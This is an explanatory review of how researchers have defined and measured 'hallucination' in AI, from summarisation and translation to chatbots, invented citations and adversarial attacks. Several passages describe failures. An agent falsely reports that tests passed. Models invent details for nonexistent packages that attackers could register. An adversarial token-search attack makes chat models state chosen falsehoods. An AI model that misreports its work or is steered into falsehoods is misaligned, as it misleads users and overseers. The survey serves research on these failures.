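| Summaries | The article | Any unsupported words | Human summaries that add facts; poor use of the article | Choosing the summary that best follows from the article |

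The same percentage can mean very different things in translation and summarisation. Agarwal and colleagues deliberately searched for total failures and could cause them in 73% of their test sentences. The 73% of BERTS2S's summaries that contained a hallucination were ordinary output, and a single word could be enough for a summary to count. Guerreiro and colleagues excluded mistranslated names from their definition because a wrong name is still an attempt at translation, but Maynez and colleagues counted "Zac Goldwin" for Zac Goldsmith as a hallucination. Translation researchers would presumably have reported far more hallucinations on ordinary text if they had used the summarisation definition.

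These failures probably have a cause in common. A program that has learned to write fluently can continue with a plausible phrase that has little basis in its source, whether the phrase concerns a fork, a hotel or a party leader. But a remedy for one task does not easily transfer to another. Raunak and colleagues suggested filtering mismatched pairs out of the training data, which makes sense for translation, where both halves of a pair should have the same meaning. A strict filter would remove about three quarters of the BBC summaries, if the 500 that Maynez and colleagues examined are typical.

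Methods for detecting hallucinated translations may not work on summaries either. Guerreiro and colleagues detected hallucinated translations by their low probability, whereas Maynez and colleagues expected that unfaithful summaries would often have a reasonable probability. Maynez and colleagues did not test this directly, but it is plausible. There are relatively few ways to translate a German sentence, so a system that uses the source at all should give an unrelated translation a low probability. An article can be summarized in many more ways, and a program trained on journalists' introductions has learned to give added details a reasonable probability.

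### Later use of the narrow sense

Even researchers who checked output only against its source still disagreed about what "hallucination" covered. *FEQA* (2020), which appeared in the same month as the study by Maynez and colleagues, used the word only for information absent from the source and called information that conflicts with the source "contradiction".

The meaning of "intrinsic" also shifted. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) applied the division to captions, where an intrinsic error is an object that is wrong or definitely not in the picture, and an extrinsic one is an object that nobody can verify from the picture. In this version, an error is intrinsic if the source rules it out. Maynez and colleagues had classified errors by where their material came from, so the two versions can classify the same error differently. When one program called Goldsmith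 a "former London mayoral candidate", they classed the error as intrinsic because the words echo the article. It would be extrinsic under the later version because the article neither confirms nor denies it.

Researchers still use CHAIR to test models that combine vision and language. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) both use it with the same two formulas. Since a program can improve its CHAIR score by mentioning fewer objects, *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports recall, the share of the objects in a picture that the caption names.

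The captions have changed more than the measure. In 2018 they averaged about nine words, whereas the 2025 and 2026 tests that use CHAIR allow up to 512 tokens. If each mention of an object had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a caption with three objects would contain an error about 14% of the time, and one with 20 objects about 64% of the time. A recent model can therefore have a much higher CHAIR<sub>s</sub> than a 2018 model even if it is no more likely to invent any particular object.

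## False and invented statements in chat models

Researchers had judged captions, translations and summaries by whether the source picture or text supported them. People who ask a chatbot a question usually give it no such source, so from 2021 chatbot developers began checking statements against facts about the world instead. They still called the errors "hallucinations".

### From the source to the world

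In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) credited the "hallucination" problem to Maynez and colleagues, who had counted anything the article did not support, even if it was true. But Shuster and colleagues described the problem as "plausible looking statements that are factually incorrect". Their first example came from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. When they asked it about Kyunghyun Cho, a machine learning researcher at New York University, it described him as a former Go champion working at Google/DeepMind and listed his prizes. GPT-3 had not been given a biography against which its answer could be checked, and Cho identified the false statements himself.

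Shuster and colleagues then compared BART, a smaller language model, with versions that first retrieved passages from Wikipedia. Researchers from their own laboratory read 100 replies on topics absent from the training conversations and judged whether any part of each reply was "factually incorrect" or a mixture of ideas. They found such errors in 68.2% of replies without retrieval and 7.9% of those from the best version with retrieval. BART wrote, for example, that the French footballer Thierry Henry was born in 1931 and had played for England's youth teams. A version with retrieval gave the right year, 1977. When the best version retrieved 25 passages instead of five, its error rate rose to 19.8%.

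In practice, Shuster and colleagues used a copy of Wikipedia to represent "the world". One reply called Thierry Henry the current manager of Monaco, a job he had since left. They did not count this as false because he still held the job when their copy was current.

A few months later the new sense reached a wider public. On 16 July 2021, Facebook AI, part of the company now called Meta, published *Blender Bot 2.0*, which announced a chatbot that could search the internet. The announcement said that GPT-3 and the first BlenderBot "hallucinate knowledge — that is, confidently state information that isn't correct". This definition mentions no source, and it adds confidence, which Maynez and colleagues had not required. Facebook AI reported a hallucination rate of 3.0% for the new chatbot, against 9.1% for the old one.

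Meta used the word "hallucination" again for a system that produced references. *Galactica* (2022) describes a language model trained on scientific text in which a special token marked citations. A researcher could write a sentence and have the model predict which paper to cite. *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, the technical summary released with the largest version, warns that the model is "often prone to hallucination", particularly on less-cited topics, and that high-quality training text does not prevent this. It offers "no guarantees of truthful output", so hallucination was again judged by whether the output was true.

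The public could try Galactica for only a few days in November 2022. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It’s Broken and Terrible* reported that some of its citations named real authors but led to papers that did not exist. According to The Decoder's *Danger to science*, critics mainly complained that Galactica's convincing output could be grossly wrong or only slightly off, for instance in a date or a reference. Every result came with a warning that "Language Models are prone to hallucinate text", which AI Business' *Meta’s Galactica AI Criticized as ‘Dangerous’ for Science* and Analytics India Magazine both repeated.

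OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, less than two weeks after Meta withdrew the Galactica demo. OpenAI (2022) wrote in its announcement that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and that this was hard to fix partly because one stage of training had "no source of truth". The company did not use the word "hallucinate", but many news outlets, including the New York Times, soon called the errors of ChatGPT and similar chatbots "hallucinations".

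In November 2023 the Cambridge Dictionary made "hallucinate" its Word of the Year and drew attention to the new meaning. Cambridge Dictionary (2023) explained that AI models had sometimes "made something up" that was not true, and that people called these mistakes "hallucinations or confabulations". The phrase "made something up" describes Galactica's non-existent papers well, but it fits less naturally with a wrong birth year for a real footballer, which Shuster and colleagues had also counted as a hallucination.

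### Joining and dividing the two standards

Researchers had meanwhile tried to define hallucination in a way that covered both kinds of error. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, which appeared early in 2022, defines it as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". A reader can often recognise nonsense without a source but needs one to judge faithfulness. An ordinary false answer from a chatbot fits neither part of the definition. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for a birthday, the wrong dates it gave made sense, and no source had been provided that they could contradict.

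The survey deals with this by treating world knowledge as the source when a program answers questions. In one of its examples, a program describes the Dow Jones Industrial Average as an index of 30 stock indexes, when it is an index of 30 companies' shares. The survey calls this error intrinsic, its word for output that contradicts the source, although the user had supplied only a short question. According to Liu and colleagues, many later works stretched the meaning of "source" in the same way.

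This was a choice about wording, since the survey also distinguishes faithfulness to a source from *factuality*, or agreement with fact. It notes that some researchers had treated the source as the fact, which makes the two terms indistinguishable. It also found that researchers tolerated unsupported material more readily in open conversation than in summaries, because a chatbot should be engaging as well as faithful. But some work on dialogue in 2022 still counted a true statement, or even an expression of feeling, as a hallucination if the supplied text did not support it.

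Later surveys turned the distinction into a classification. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) describes an influential version by Huang and colleagues. A *factuality* hallucination conflicts with known facts or cannot be verified from them. An example is the answer that a person named Sarah Collins was the first to reach Mars. A *faithfulness* hallucination departs from the user's instructions, the supplied text or the answer's own logic.

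The second category is much broader than unfaithfulness in summaries. In one example, a model asked to translate a sentence into Arabic replies with an English sentence about plastic in the ocean. The reply is true but does not follow the user's instruction. In another example, a model answers "5+5x5" with 50, which counts as a fault of logic and therefore of faithfulness, though it is also a factual error by the ordinary rules of arithmetic.

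The older terms changed too. Alansari and Luqman define an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the source document, but in their example a model attributes *Pride and Prejudice* to Charles Dickens when the user has supplied no document. Someone who reads that a system has few "intrinsic hallucinations" must therefore check the method to tell whether the system is good at following documents or at recalling facts.

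### Where the standards disagree

In the example from Liu and colleagues, the reply that Sherlock Holmes has no real address is true but contradicts the supplied passage. The answer "221B Baker Street" would have been faithful to the passage but wrong about the real London. A longer answer could satisfy both standards: "The passage says 221B Baker Street, but Holmes is a fictional character." The conflict arises because the question does not specify whether the user is asking about the passage or the real world.

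A more common conflict occurs in summaries. Cao and colleagues found in 2022 that content in a summary could be true even if the article did not support it, like the election year in the summary of the Goldsmith story. According to the survey from the same year, such additions can make a summary more informative, but most researchers treat them with caution because a reader who has only the article cannot check them.

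Language models can reproduce real people's email addresses and telephone numbers from their training text. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* classes this as hallucination because the private details are not in the input. Those details are factually correct, however, and a correct number breaches privacy more than an invented one.

Chat models also repeat facts that have gone out of date. Facebook AI pointed out that GPT-3 and the first BlenderBot still described the American footballer Tom Brady as a New England Patriots player, although he had won the 2021 Super Bowl with Tampa Bay. It attributed this error to the models' fixed memory and then described hallucination as a separate, worse problem. But it defined hallucination as confidently stating incorrect information, which also covers the claim about Brady.

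HalluLens, a set of tests that Bang and colleagues published in 2025, offers a way to separate the two problems. As Liu and colleagues describe it, HalluLens measures extrinsic hallucination against the model's training data. By that standard, a model hallucinates when it adds a claim with no basis in its training text, but makes only a factual error when it repeats an outdated statement from that text. HALoGEN, another test from 2025, instead checks each claim against outside sources, counts the false ones as hallucinations, and then sorts them by whether the training data contained the mistake. HALoGEN would count the claim about Brady as a hallucination, but HalluLens would not.

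The table applies all three references to the cases above. Nobody searched the training text for these examples, so the last column gives only the likely result.

| Output | Supplied text | The world | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holmes is fictional and has no real address | Contradicts it | True | Supported |
| The year 2016, added to a summary | Unsupported | True | Probably supported |
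| A real telephone number, recalled from training | Unsupported | True | Supported |
| Brady plays for the Patriots | None | False by 2021 | Supported by older text |
| Henry was born in 1931 | None | False | Probably unsupported |

The training-data standard is useful for finding the causes of errors, since outdated training text and unsupported guesses need different fixes. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to believe an answer. It is also hard for outsiders to apply, because companies rarely publish their training data.

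### Invented references and packages

Some of these difficulties don't arise with fabrications, because a paper or a piece of software either exists or does not. Fabrications are also corrected differently from other factual errors. An editor can correct Henry's birth year and keep the sentence, but a paper that nobody wrote has no correct page number.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, searched for invented references in all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology. Their method had three stages:

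1. Software extracted 741,656 references and selected those that appeared to cite work from the field's own conferences or the preprint site arXiv.
2. It compared each title with the titles in several large catalogues and flagged a reference if no title scored at least 0.9 for similarity.
3. The researchers checked the flagged references by hand, and stopped checking a paper once they had found one invented reference in it.

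The similarity score was

$$1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

where $d$ is the number of single-character changes that turn one title into the other, and $|s|$ is the length of a title in characters. Two titles of 60 characters could therefore differ by six changes and still match, which allows for typing errors.

The software flagged references in 2,950 papers, and the researchers confirmed at least one invented reference in 295 of them. Twenty of these papers were from 2024 (0.28% of that year's total) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP 2025, the most recent meeting, the share was 3.7%. These are minimum figures, because the search covered only some references and the researchers gave authors the benefit of the doubt. The hand check was needed because only about 5% of papers with a single flagged reference contained an invented one, compared with 77% of those with four or more.

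A few of the references may be badly garbled versions of real papers, because Sakai and colleagues counted a reference as invented if the closest real paper differed in at least two key details, such as its authors and venue. They warn against assuming that a chatbot wrote every one, since authors may have copied false entries from Google Scholar or reference management software. Still, a more than ninefold rise in the rate of invented references within a year is hard to explain without chatbots, even if some authors got the invented references indirectly.

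Programmers face a similar problem with packages, ready-made code they download from public registries. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) tested 17 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The researchers wrote 270 requests that no program could satisfy and 91 similar ones that had a solution. Some of the impossible requests named packages that did not exist, some asked for algorithms that mathematicians have proved impossible, and others set contradictory requirements.

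Dasu and colleagues distinguish hallucination from ordinary programming error by asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without changing what it relies on. If a sorting program stops one item too early, that is an error, because the debugger can correct the limit. Importing a module that does not exist is a hallucination, because no correction to the rest of the code will help.

Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138. It classified 54% of the responses to impossible requests as hallucinations and 31% as refusals. The rest were sound in some other way, such as by correcting a misspelled name. The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 solvable requests.

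Plausible package names were the hardest test. The models treated non-existent packages as real in 94% of cases for JavaScript, 87% for Rust and 63% for Python, but the figure was only 14% for misspelled names of real packages. The JavaScript and Rust figures rest on 22 requests, and DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, failed on all of them. When a user asked for help with a made-up package called dotenv-vault-lite, it supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models failed on that request.

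The hallucination rate on requests involving impossible algorithms or contradictory requirements fell from 84% in the smallest models to 32% in the largest. For non-existent packages and software features, it fell only from 88% to 61%. A general theorem can help a model reject many impossible requests, but no theorem shows that a particular name is missing from a registry. The 17 models did not include the leading commercial ones, which may do better.

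In most of the requests about packages, the user had already supplied the false name, and the model accepted it and invented the details, so these rates do not measure how often models invent package names unprompted. This is more like the question about the capital of Freedonia than a false reference that nobody asked for. The framing of the request also affected the hallucination rate, which was 64% for requests framed as examples for a company's internal documents and 43% for requests from somebody who claimed to be learning the language.

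An invented package can also become real. Attackers can register a name that models tend to produce, so that a programmer who follows the model's instructions installs the attacker's code. Searching the registry then no longer protects the programmer, because the search will find the attacker's package. Dasu and colleagues call hallucinations of this kind "relative", because they are false now but could become true. They call a hallucination "absolute" if it can never become true, such as an invented program that shrinks every possible file without losing information.

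### False reports of an agent's own actions

In 43% of the hallucinations in this test, the model's code would have run, but a comment, a name or the explanation described it as doing something it could not do. Checking such a description requires examining the code, since no registry or encyclopaedia covers it.

The same difficulty arises with *agents*, language models that carry out tasks over many steps by editing files, running programs or using websites. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program and run its tests. The agent edits the program and reports that it ran the tests and they all passed, but the log contains no test run. The log is the reference here, so the report is false even if the program would have passed every test.

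Liu and colleagues trace the extension of "hallucination" to agents through MIRAGE-Bench, a test published in 2025. Under MIRAGE-Bench, an action is a hallucination if it is unfaithful to the instructions, the record of earlier steps or what the agent has observed. This covers more than false reports, since an agent that tries to press a button missing from the page would be hallucinating without making any statement to the user.

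For an agent, the right answer can also change during the task. Liu and colleagues give the example of an agent that claims to see an object in a simulated world. Whether the claim is true may depend on whether the agent has already picked up a lamp or opened a door, so a fixed list of correct answers would not be enough to check it.

A log can show that a model's report of completed work is false, but not whether the model was lying. The model may have produced "all tests passed" because those words often come at the end of a programming task, or it may have had the information that the tests never ran and concealed it. Only the second would be deception in the usual sense, and establishing it takes further evidence, such as a statement in the model's written reasoning that the tests were skipped.

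The coding test contains some evidence of this sort. In about 19% of the hallucinations, the model warned that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. Ignorance cannot fully explain these responses, and deception does not describe them well because the model warned the user. About 66% were confident and carried no warning. The text of those responses does not show whether the model had no information about the problem or left it out.

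## Errors on adversarial and unfamiliar inputs

Some writers also use "hallucination" for errors on adversarial inputs and on inputs unlike the training data.

### Who used the word

Researchers who attacked object detectors in 2017 and 2018 had plainer names for their attacks. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, defined an adversarial example as one "adjusted to produce a wrong label". Eykholt and colleagues used stickers to make a detector report stop signs that weren't there, which they called a "Creation Attack". They called hiding a real sign a "Disappearance Attack". *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) similarly distinguishes an "Appearing Attack" from a "Hiding Attack".

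Journalists preferred the more vivid word "hallucination" when describing adversarial attacks. Popular Science's *Fooling the machine* describes an attack that shows a driverless car "a kind of a hallucination". Tom Simonite's WIRED article of 9 March 2018 was headlined "AI has a hallucination problem that's proving tough to fix". Language Log said the article was all about adversarial attacks, then applied the word to Google Translate's response to random vowels, which nobody had carefully designed to fool it.

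Braunegg and colleagues adopted the word the following year in *APRICOT*. They imagined a patch on a road that makes a self-driving car swerve to avoid "a hallucinated collision". They classified their patches as a "false positive" attack, as opposed to "false negative" attacks that hide real objects, and used "hallucinate" for the false positives. WIRED had used the word more broadly, including for stop signs that software had missed.

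In *AI Hallucinations*, Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024) list adversarial attacks among the uses of the word, citing *APRICOT* as the example. They collected 333 definitions from papers published between 2013 and 2023, but only ones about language models, so their review cannot show how common the adversarial use was.

By 2023, Wikipedia's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)* covered adversarial errors and chatbots' falsehoods in one article. It drew on Simonite for its adversarial examples, which included a photograph of two skiers that Google's software rated 91% likely to be a dog. The grouping therefore seems to have come mainly from journalists, with Wikipedia repeating it and researchers contributing occasional uses. In machine translation, however, researchers were already using the word in 2017 for output on unfamiliar text, and in 2018 for output on sentences they had altered.

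### How an attack works

An image classifier scores each category and reports the one with the highest score. If every possible image were a point on a map, the images the classifier labels "dog" would fill some regions and those it labels "cat" would fill others. The border between them is a *decision boundary*. An attacker starts with an image on the correct side and searches for a small change that moves it across the boundary.

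A simplified classifier shows why the change can be so small. Suppose it multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. A total above zero means "dog" and a total below zero means "cat". A photograph of a dog scores 0.5. The attacker darkens each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. This lowers the score by

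$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1$$

and the new total of −0.5 means "cat". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.01. Real networks are more complicated, but an attacker who has a copy of one can compute how its scores respond to each pixel and adjust the image step by step.

A printed patch is harder to design, because it has to work from many angles and distances. Braunegg and colleagues therefore chose the patch that worked best on average:

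$$\hat{p} = \arg\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[L(f(t(x,p)),\,y')\big]$$

Here $p$ is a candidate patch, $x$ is a background photograph, and $t$ places the patch in the photograph at a random position, size and rotation. The loss $L$ is low when the detector $f$ reports the intended object $y'$. When the researchers digitally pasted the finished patches into photographs, Faster R-CNN reported some object at 77% of the patches, twice the rate for printed patches.

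In the digital test, the detectors often reported square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts. Calling this a hallucination is debatable, since the image did contain a square or round shape and the detector gave it the wrong name.

In May 2019 WIRED ran an article headed "Artificial Intelligence May Not 'Hallucinate' After All". According to Wikipedia's summary of the argument, an altered picture of a dog may contain tiny patterns that appear in genuine photographs only when the subject is a cat. The program would then be detecting a real pattern that people cannot see. Other researchers challenged this account, partly because models can also rely on superficial patterns.

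A chatbot can invent an answer without an adversary. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for a birthday, they did not search for a wording that would make it fail. Adversarial attacks also differ in that they usually start from an input the model handles correctly, whereas a model with no information about a birthday will probably get it wrong however the user phrases the question.

### Are chatbots' falsehoods adversarial examples?

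In *LLM Lies*, Yao, Ning and colleagues (2023) argue that hallucinations may be "another view of adversarial examples" and a basic characteristic of language models. They define a hallucination as a response that does not agree with the facts, and support their argument with a theorem and an attack.

The theorem concerns attention, the operation by which a language model combines information from different tokens. In simplified form, the output at position $i$ is a weighted average:

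$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,W_V e_j, \qquad \sum_j A_{ij} = 1$$

where $e_j$ is the list of numbers that represents token $j$, $W_V$ is a fixed table of numbers that transforms it, and $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $j$ receives. Yao and colleagues claim that somebody who can change the $e_j$ freely can obtain any output. To obtain the output that corresponds to a chosen token $t$, their proof changes every $e_j$ into $e_t$. All the items in the average are then identical, so the result is $W_V e_t$ whatever the weights.

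The algebra is right, but it shows little about hallucination. The change replaces the whole input with copies of the chosen token, so it is not small. The proof covers only a single attention step rather than a complete model, and it applies equally to true and false outputs.

The attack is better evidence. It had three steps:

1. The researchers collected general-knowledge questions that the model answered correctly, such as who won the 2020 US presidential election.
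2. They altered each answer to make it false, for example by replacing Joe Biden with Donald Trump.
3. A program computed which replacement tokens in the question would most increase the probability of the false answer, tested a sample of them, kept the best and repeated the process.

In one version, the program started from the real question and replaced only a few tokens. In the other, it started from random tokens. Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight chat model, produced the chosen falsehood 92% of the time with the first version and 81% with the second. For LLaMA2-7B-chat, the figures were 54% and 31%. The unrounded percentages are all multiples of 1/26, so the test may have used as few as 26 questions.

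Some of the altered questions also contained part of the false answer. The one that made Vicuna name Barry Diller as the founder of Apple contained "Barry", and the one that produced the answer that Napoleon was the sixteenth US president contained "Napole". When Vicuna said the capital of France was in London, the question contained "UK".

The attack shows that somebody can make these models state a chosen falsehood, but not that falsehoods arise in the same way when nobody is searching for them. Yao and colleagues started only from questions that the model could answer, whereas many invented answers probably occur because the model lacks the information. An attacker can also use the same kind of search to produce output that is harmful but not false. Yao and colleagues warn that criminals could use meaningless prompts to deliver illegal messages.

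They also tested a defence, based on how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens of the answer. The measure is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$. It is low when one token has nearly all the probability. With a limit of 1.6, the model still answered all the original questions but refused 46% of the prompts built from random tokens and 62% of the altered questions. Since the model had answered all the original questions correctly, this does not show whether the limit would stop a false answer to an ordinary question.

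Later work makes the connection between adversarial errors and ordinary use more plausible. *SECA* (2025) criticizes earlier attacks for producing unrealistic prompts, and requires the altered prompt to be coherent and to mean the same as the original. In its example, a model answers a simple algebra question correctly but may get it wrong when the question begins "If doubling the value of p". A user could type that by chance, so such a search can find errors that people would meet without an attacker. The method still explains only errors that disappear when the wording changes. The word "hallucination" is still used for errors produced by attacks, as in the title of *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026).

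### Unfamiliar text in translation

The clearest measurements of distribution shift come from translation. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained one neural and one statistical German–English system on each of five domains (law, medicine, computing, the Koran and subtitles), then tested every system on all five. The neural system trained on medical text scored 39.4 BLEU on medical text but only 3.9 on law, where the statistical system trained on medical text scored 10.2.

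Koehn and Knowles gave the translation systems the German subtitle "Schaue um dich herum", meaning "Look around you". The neural system trained on computing texts produced "Switches to paused", and the one trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls". The statistical system trained on medical text produced "Schaue by dich around", which is obviously useless. They warned that "hallucinated content" from the neural systems would mislead users, but did not count how often it occurred.

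Müller and colleagues did count fluent but unrelated translations, as did Wang and Sennrich after them. Both groups trained their systems on the medical texts and tested them on the other four domains. The first five rows of the table come from Müller and colleagues and the last two from Wang and Sennrich.

| System | Hallucinations on unfamiliar text | On medical text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard neural | 35% | 2% |
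| Statistical | 4% | 1% |
| Neural, varied splitting of words into tokens | 37% | 1% |
| Neural, defensive distillation | 33% | 3% |
| Neural, reconstruction | 29% | 1% |
| Standard neural, repeated study | 33% | 1% |
| Neural, minimum risk training | 26% | Not measured |

Distribution shift harmed the statistical system about as much as the neural one, and they averaged 11.8 and 11.7 BLEU, respectively, on unfamiliar text. But the statistical system's bad translations were rarely fluent, so few of them counted as hallucinations.

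Reconstruction was the most effective method that Müller and colleagues tried. It trains a system to recover the German sentence from the system's own translation, which discourages translations that lose the content of the source. Defensive distillation, originally developed to protect image classifiers from adversarial attacks, trains a second model on the first model's translations. It reduced hallucinations by only two percentage points. The evaluation used one judge and 400 sentences of unfamiliar text, so that reduction could easily be due to chance.

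Wang and Sennrich used minimum risk training, which avoids exposure bias. The system writes several complete translations of its own, and the training then adjusts it to reduce

$$\sum_{\tilde{y}} P(\tilde{y}\mid x)\,\Delta(\tilde{y},y)$$

where $P(\tilde{y}\mid x)$ is the probability that the system gives to its translation $\tilde{y}$ of the sentence $x$, and $\Delta$ measures how far that translation is from the human one, $y$. Bad translations thus become less probable as wholes. Before this training, the system translated a line of the Koran about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines". Afterwards it produced "Do not apply to dleugner". That is hardly better English, but "dleugner" is at least a garbled attempt at the German word for deniers.

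The standard system hallucinated more often when it kept more candidate translations at a time, in 27% of cases with one candidate, 33% with four and 39% with 50. Wang and Sennrich explain that the first few words of a hallucination are improbable, but a system that keeps more candidates is more likely to keep the hallucination among them. Its later words can then be probable enough for the system to choose it.

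These figures describe small systems trained on a single domain. *Salute the Classic* (2024) repeated the comparison with Llama 2, a language model already trained on a huge and varied collection of text. Quality still fell sharply, by as much as 40 BLEU points when a version trained on the Koran translated legal text. But most of the paper's examples of errors are much milder, such as "slide pack" for foil packaging. Its example of a hallucination comes from a version trained on medical text, which changed the scene of a crime to "the scene of the accident". Müller and colleagues would probably not have counted this as a hallucination, since the rest of the sentence follows the source. The paper does not count translations unrelated to the source, so it cannot show how much rarer they had become. Llama 2 is also an old model now.

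### Input with no meaning

A person who heard nonsense would say "Huh?", as Language Log pointed out in 2018. Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, investigated what happens inside a model that receives meaningless input. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break down a model's internal activity $\mathbf{x}$ into separate "concepts":

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b}$$

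Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the pattern of activity for concept $i$, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is its strength, which is zero for most concepts at any one time, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant.

In the first experiment, researchers gave 1.3 million images of random noise to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and trained autoencoders to find patterns, or "concepts", in the resulting activity. They then looked for the real photographs that activated each concept most strongly. For many concepts, the top 16 photographs showed closely related things, although the autoencoders had learned only from noise. For some concepts, adding the pattern to CLIP's activity as it processed unrelated photographs made it label them as the corresponding object. Noise therefore activated patterns that CLIP also uses for real things.

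Shuffling the words of a text made a small language model activate up to 81 more concepts on average than it did for the original text. Shuffling pieces of photographs had a similar effect on CLIP. One might have expected less meaningful input to activate fewer concepts.

The last experiment used intact articles. Gemma 2B, another small language model, summarised 1,006 of them, and a separate program scored each summary from 0 for faithful to 1 for wholly unfaithful. Suresh and colleagues used the concepts that each article activated in Gemma to predict whether its summary would score above or below the median. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they suppressed ten concepts associated with high scores, the average for the quarter of summaries that had scored worst fell from 0.91 to 0.72.

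These results are consistent with a common mechanism, in which a model imposes familiar concepts on its input, whether noise or a news story. However, the evidence for this connection is indirect. The summarising experiment did not vary how familiar the articles were, so it cannot show that unfamiliarity made the summaries unfaithful. The largest language model in the study has about two billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Suresh and colleagues leave open how far the findings apply to the biggest models.

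### Kinds of input and kinds of error

Attacks and unfamiliar inputs can both cause unfaithful or false output. They also cause errors that few people would call hallucinations, and ordinary inputs can cause both kinds of error.

| Input | Invented or unsupported output | Another kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | A suitcase reported at a printed patch | A real stop sign overlooked |
| Unfamiliar | "Do not drive or use machines" for a line of the Koran | "Schaue by dich around" |
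| Ordinary | A wrong birthday for Adam Kalai | A sorting program that stops one item too early |

Translation systems can also produce unrelated output from ordinary text. Koehn and Knowles trained an English–Spanish system on about a thousandth of the available data. It translated an ordinary news phrase, "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama", as a fluent Spanish phrase about a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination. The error disappeared as they added training data. A Language Log reader reported a smaller error on a normal Hungarian sentence. Google Translate turned vizslas, a breed of dog, into aquariums and called them "aristocrats of the dog world".

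A filter that rejected strange inputs might block Yao and colleagues' random prompts and warn a user who gave a medical translation system a verse of the Koran, but it would let through an ordinary question about somebody's birthday.

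## Miscalibration and guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that errors such as DeepSeek-V3's three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday are guesses. The model probably had no information about the date, and the way developers train and test language models favours a specific date over "I don't know". This explanation connects hallucination with calibration, though good calibration can itself require a model to produce falsehoods.

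### Calibrated but wrong

Suppose that a forecaster attaches a confidence $c$ to every answer. The forecaster is calibrated if, for every value $z$ that $c$ takes,

$$\Pr[\text{the answer is right} \mid c = z] = z$$

Calibration is a weak requirement. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* points out that a forecaster who gives the average yearly chance of rain every morning is calibrated. That forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

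Calibration does not ensure truthfulness. If a model gives every date a 1/365 probability of being a person's birthday and names one date for each of 365 people, it will get about one right, as its probabilities implied, and make about 364 false statements. A truthful model can also be badly calibrated, as it would be if it named all 365 birthdays correctly but gave each answer only a 50% chance of being right.

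Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who wrote *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, needed a definition for a model that simply writes, without a question to answer. Let $g(y)$ be the probability that the model produces the statement $y$, and $p(y)$ the probability that $y$ turns up in the kind of text the model learned from. The model is calibrated if, for every $z$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(y) \mid g(y) = z\big] = z$$

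If a model is calibrated, the statements it produces with probability $z$ have an average probability of $z$ in real text. Calibration constrains only this average, so the model can still produce false statements. For example, it might produce each of 100 statements 0.1% of the time, or 10% of the time altogether. Five are true, and each makes up 2% of real text, which is also 10% altogether. The other 95 are false and never appear in real text. The model is calibrated on this group, but 95% of what it produces from the group is false.

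### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala proved that, under certain assumptions, a calibrated model must produce falsehoods at a predictable minimum rate. Their main example is a post about what somebody called Alexa Wilkins had for lunch last Tuesday. Such a fact is arbitrary, since no rule would let anyone work it out from other facts, as one can with a sum. The theorem assumes that:

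1. Each training document contains at most one such statement, and every statement in the training text is true.
2. Possible false statements vastly outnumber true ones.
3. The training text gives no reason to prefer one unseen statement to another. Each is equally likely to be true and, on average, equally common in real text.
4. The model writes without a prompt, so no misleading question can cause the error.

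Some true statements will be missing from the training text, and these make up some share of real text. A calibrated model gives unseen statements roughly the same total share of its output. Because nearly all unseen statements are false and the model cannot tell which are true, nearly all of that share goes to falsehoods.

To estimate the share, Kalai and Vempala count the facts that appear exactly once in training, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If half of the posts in a large sample report a lunch that no other post mentions, then roughly half of all new posts will report a lunch that is not in the sample. The bound is

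$$H \ge M - C - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\alpha} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\alpha)}{n}}$$

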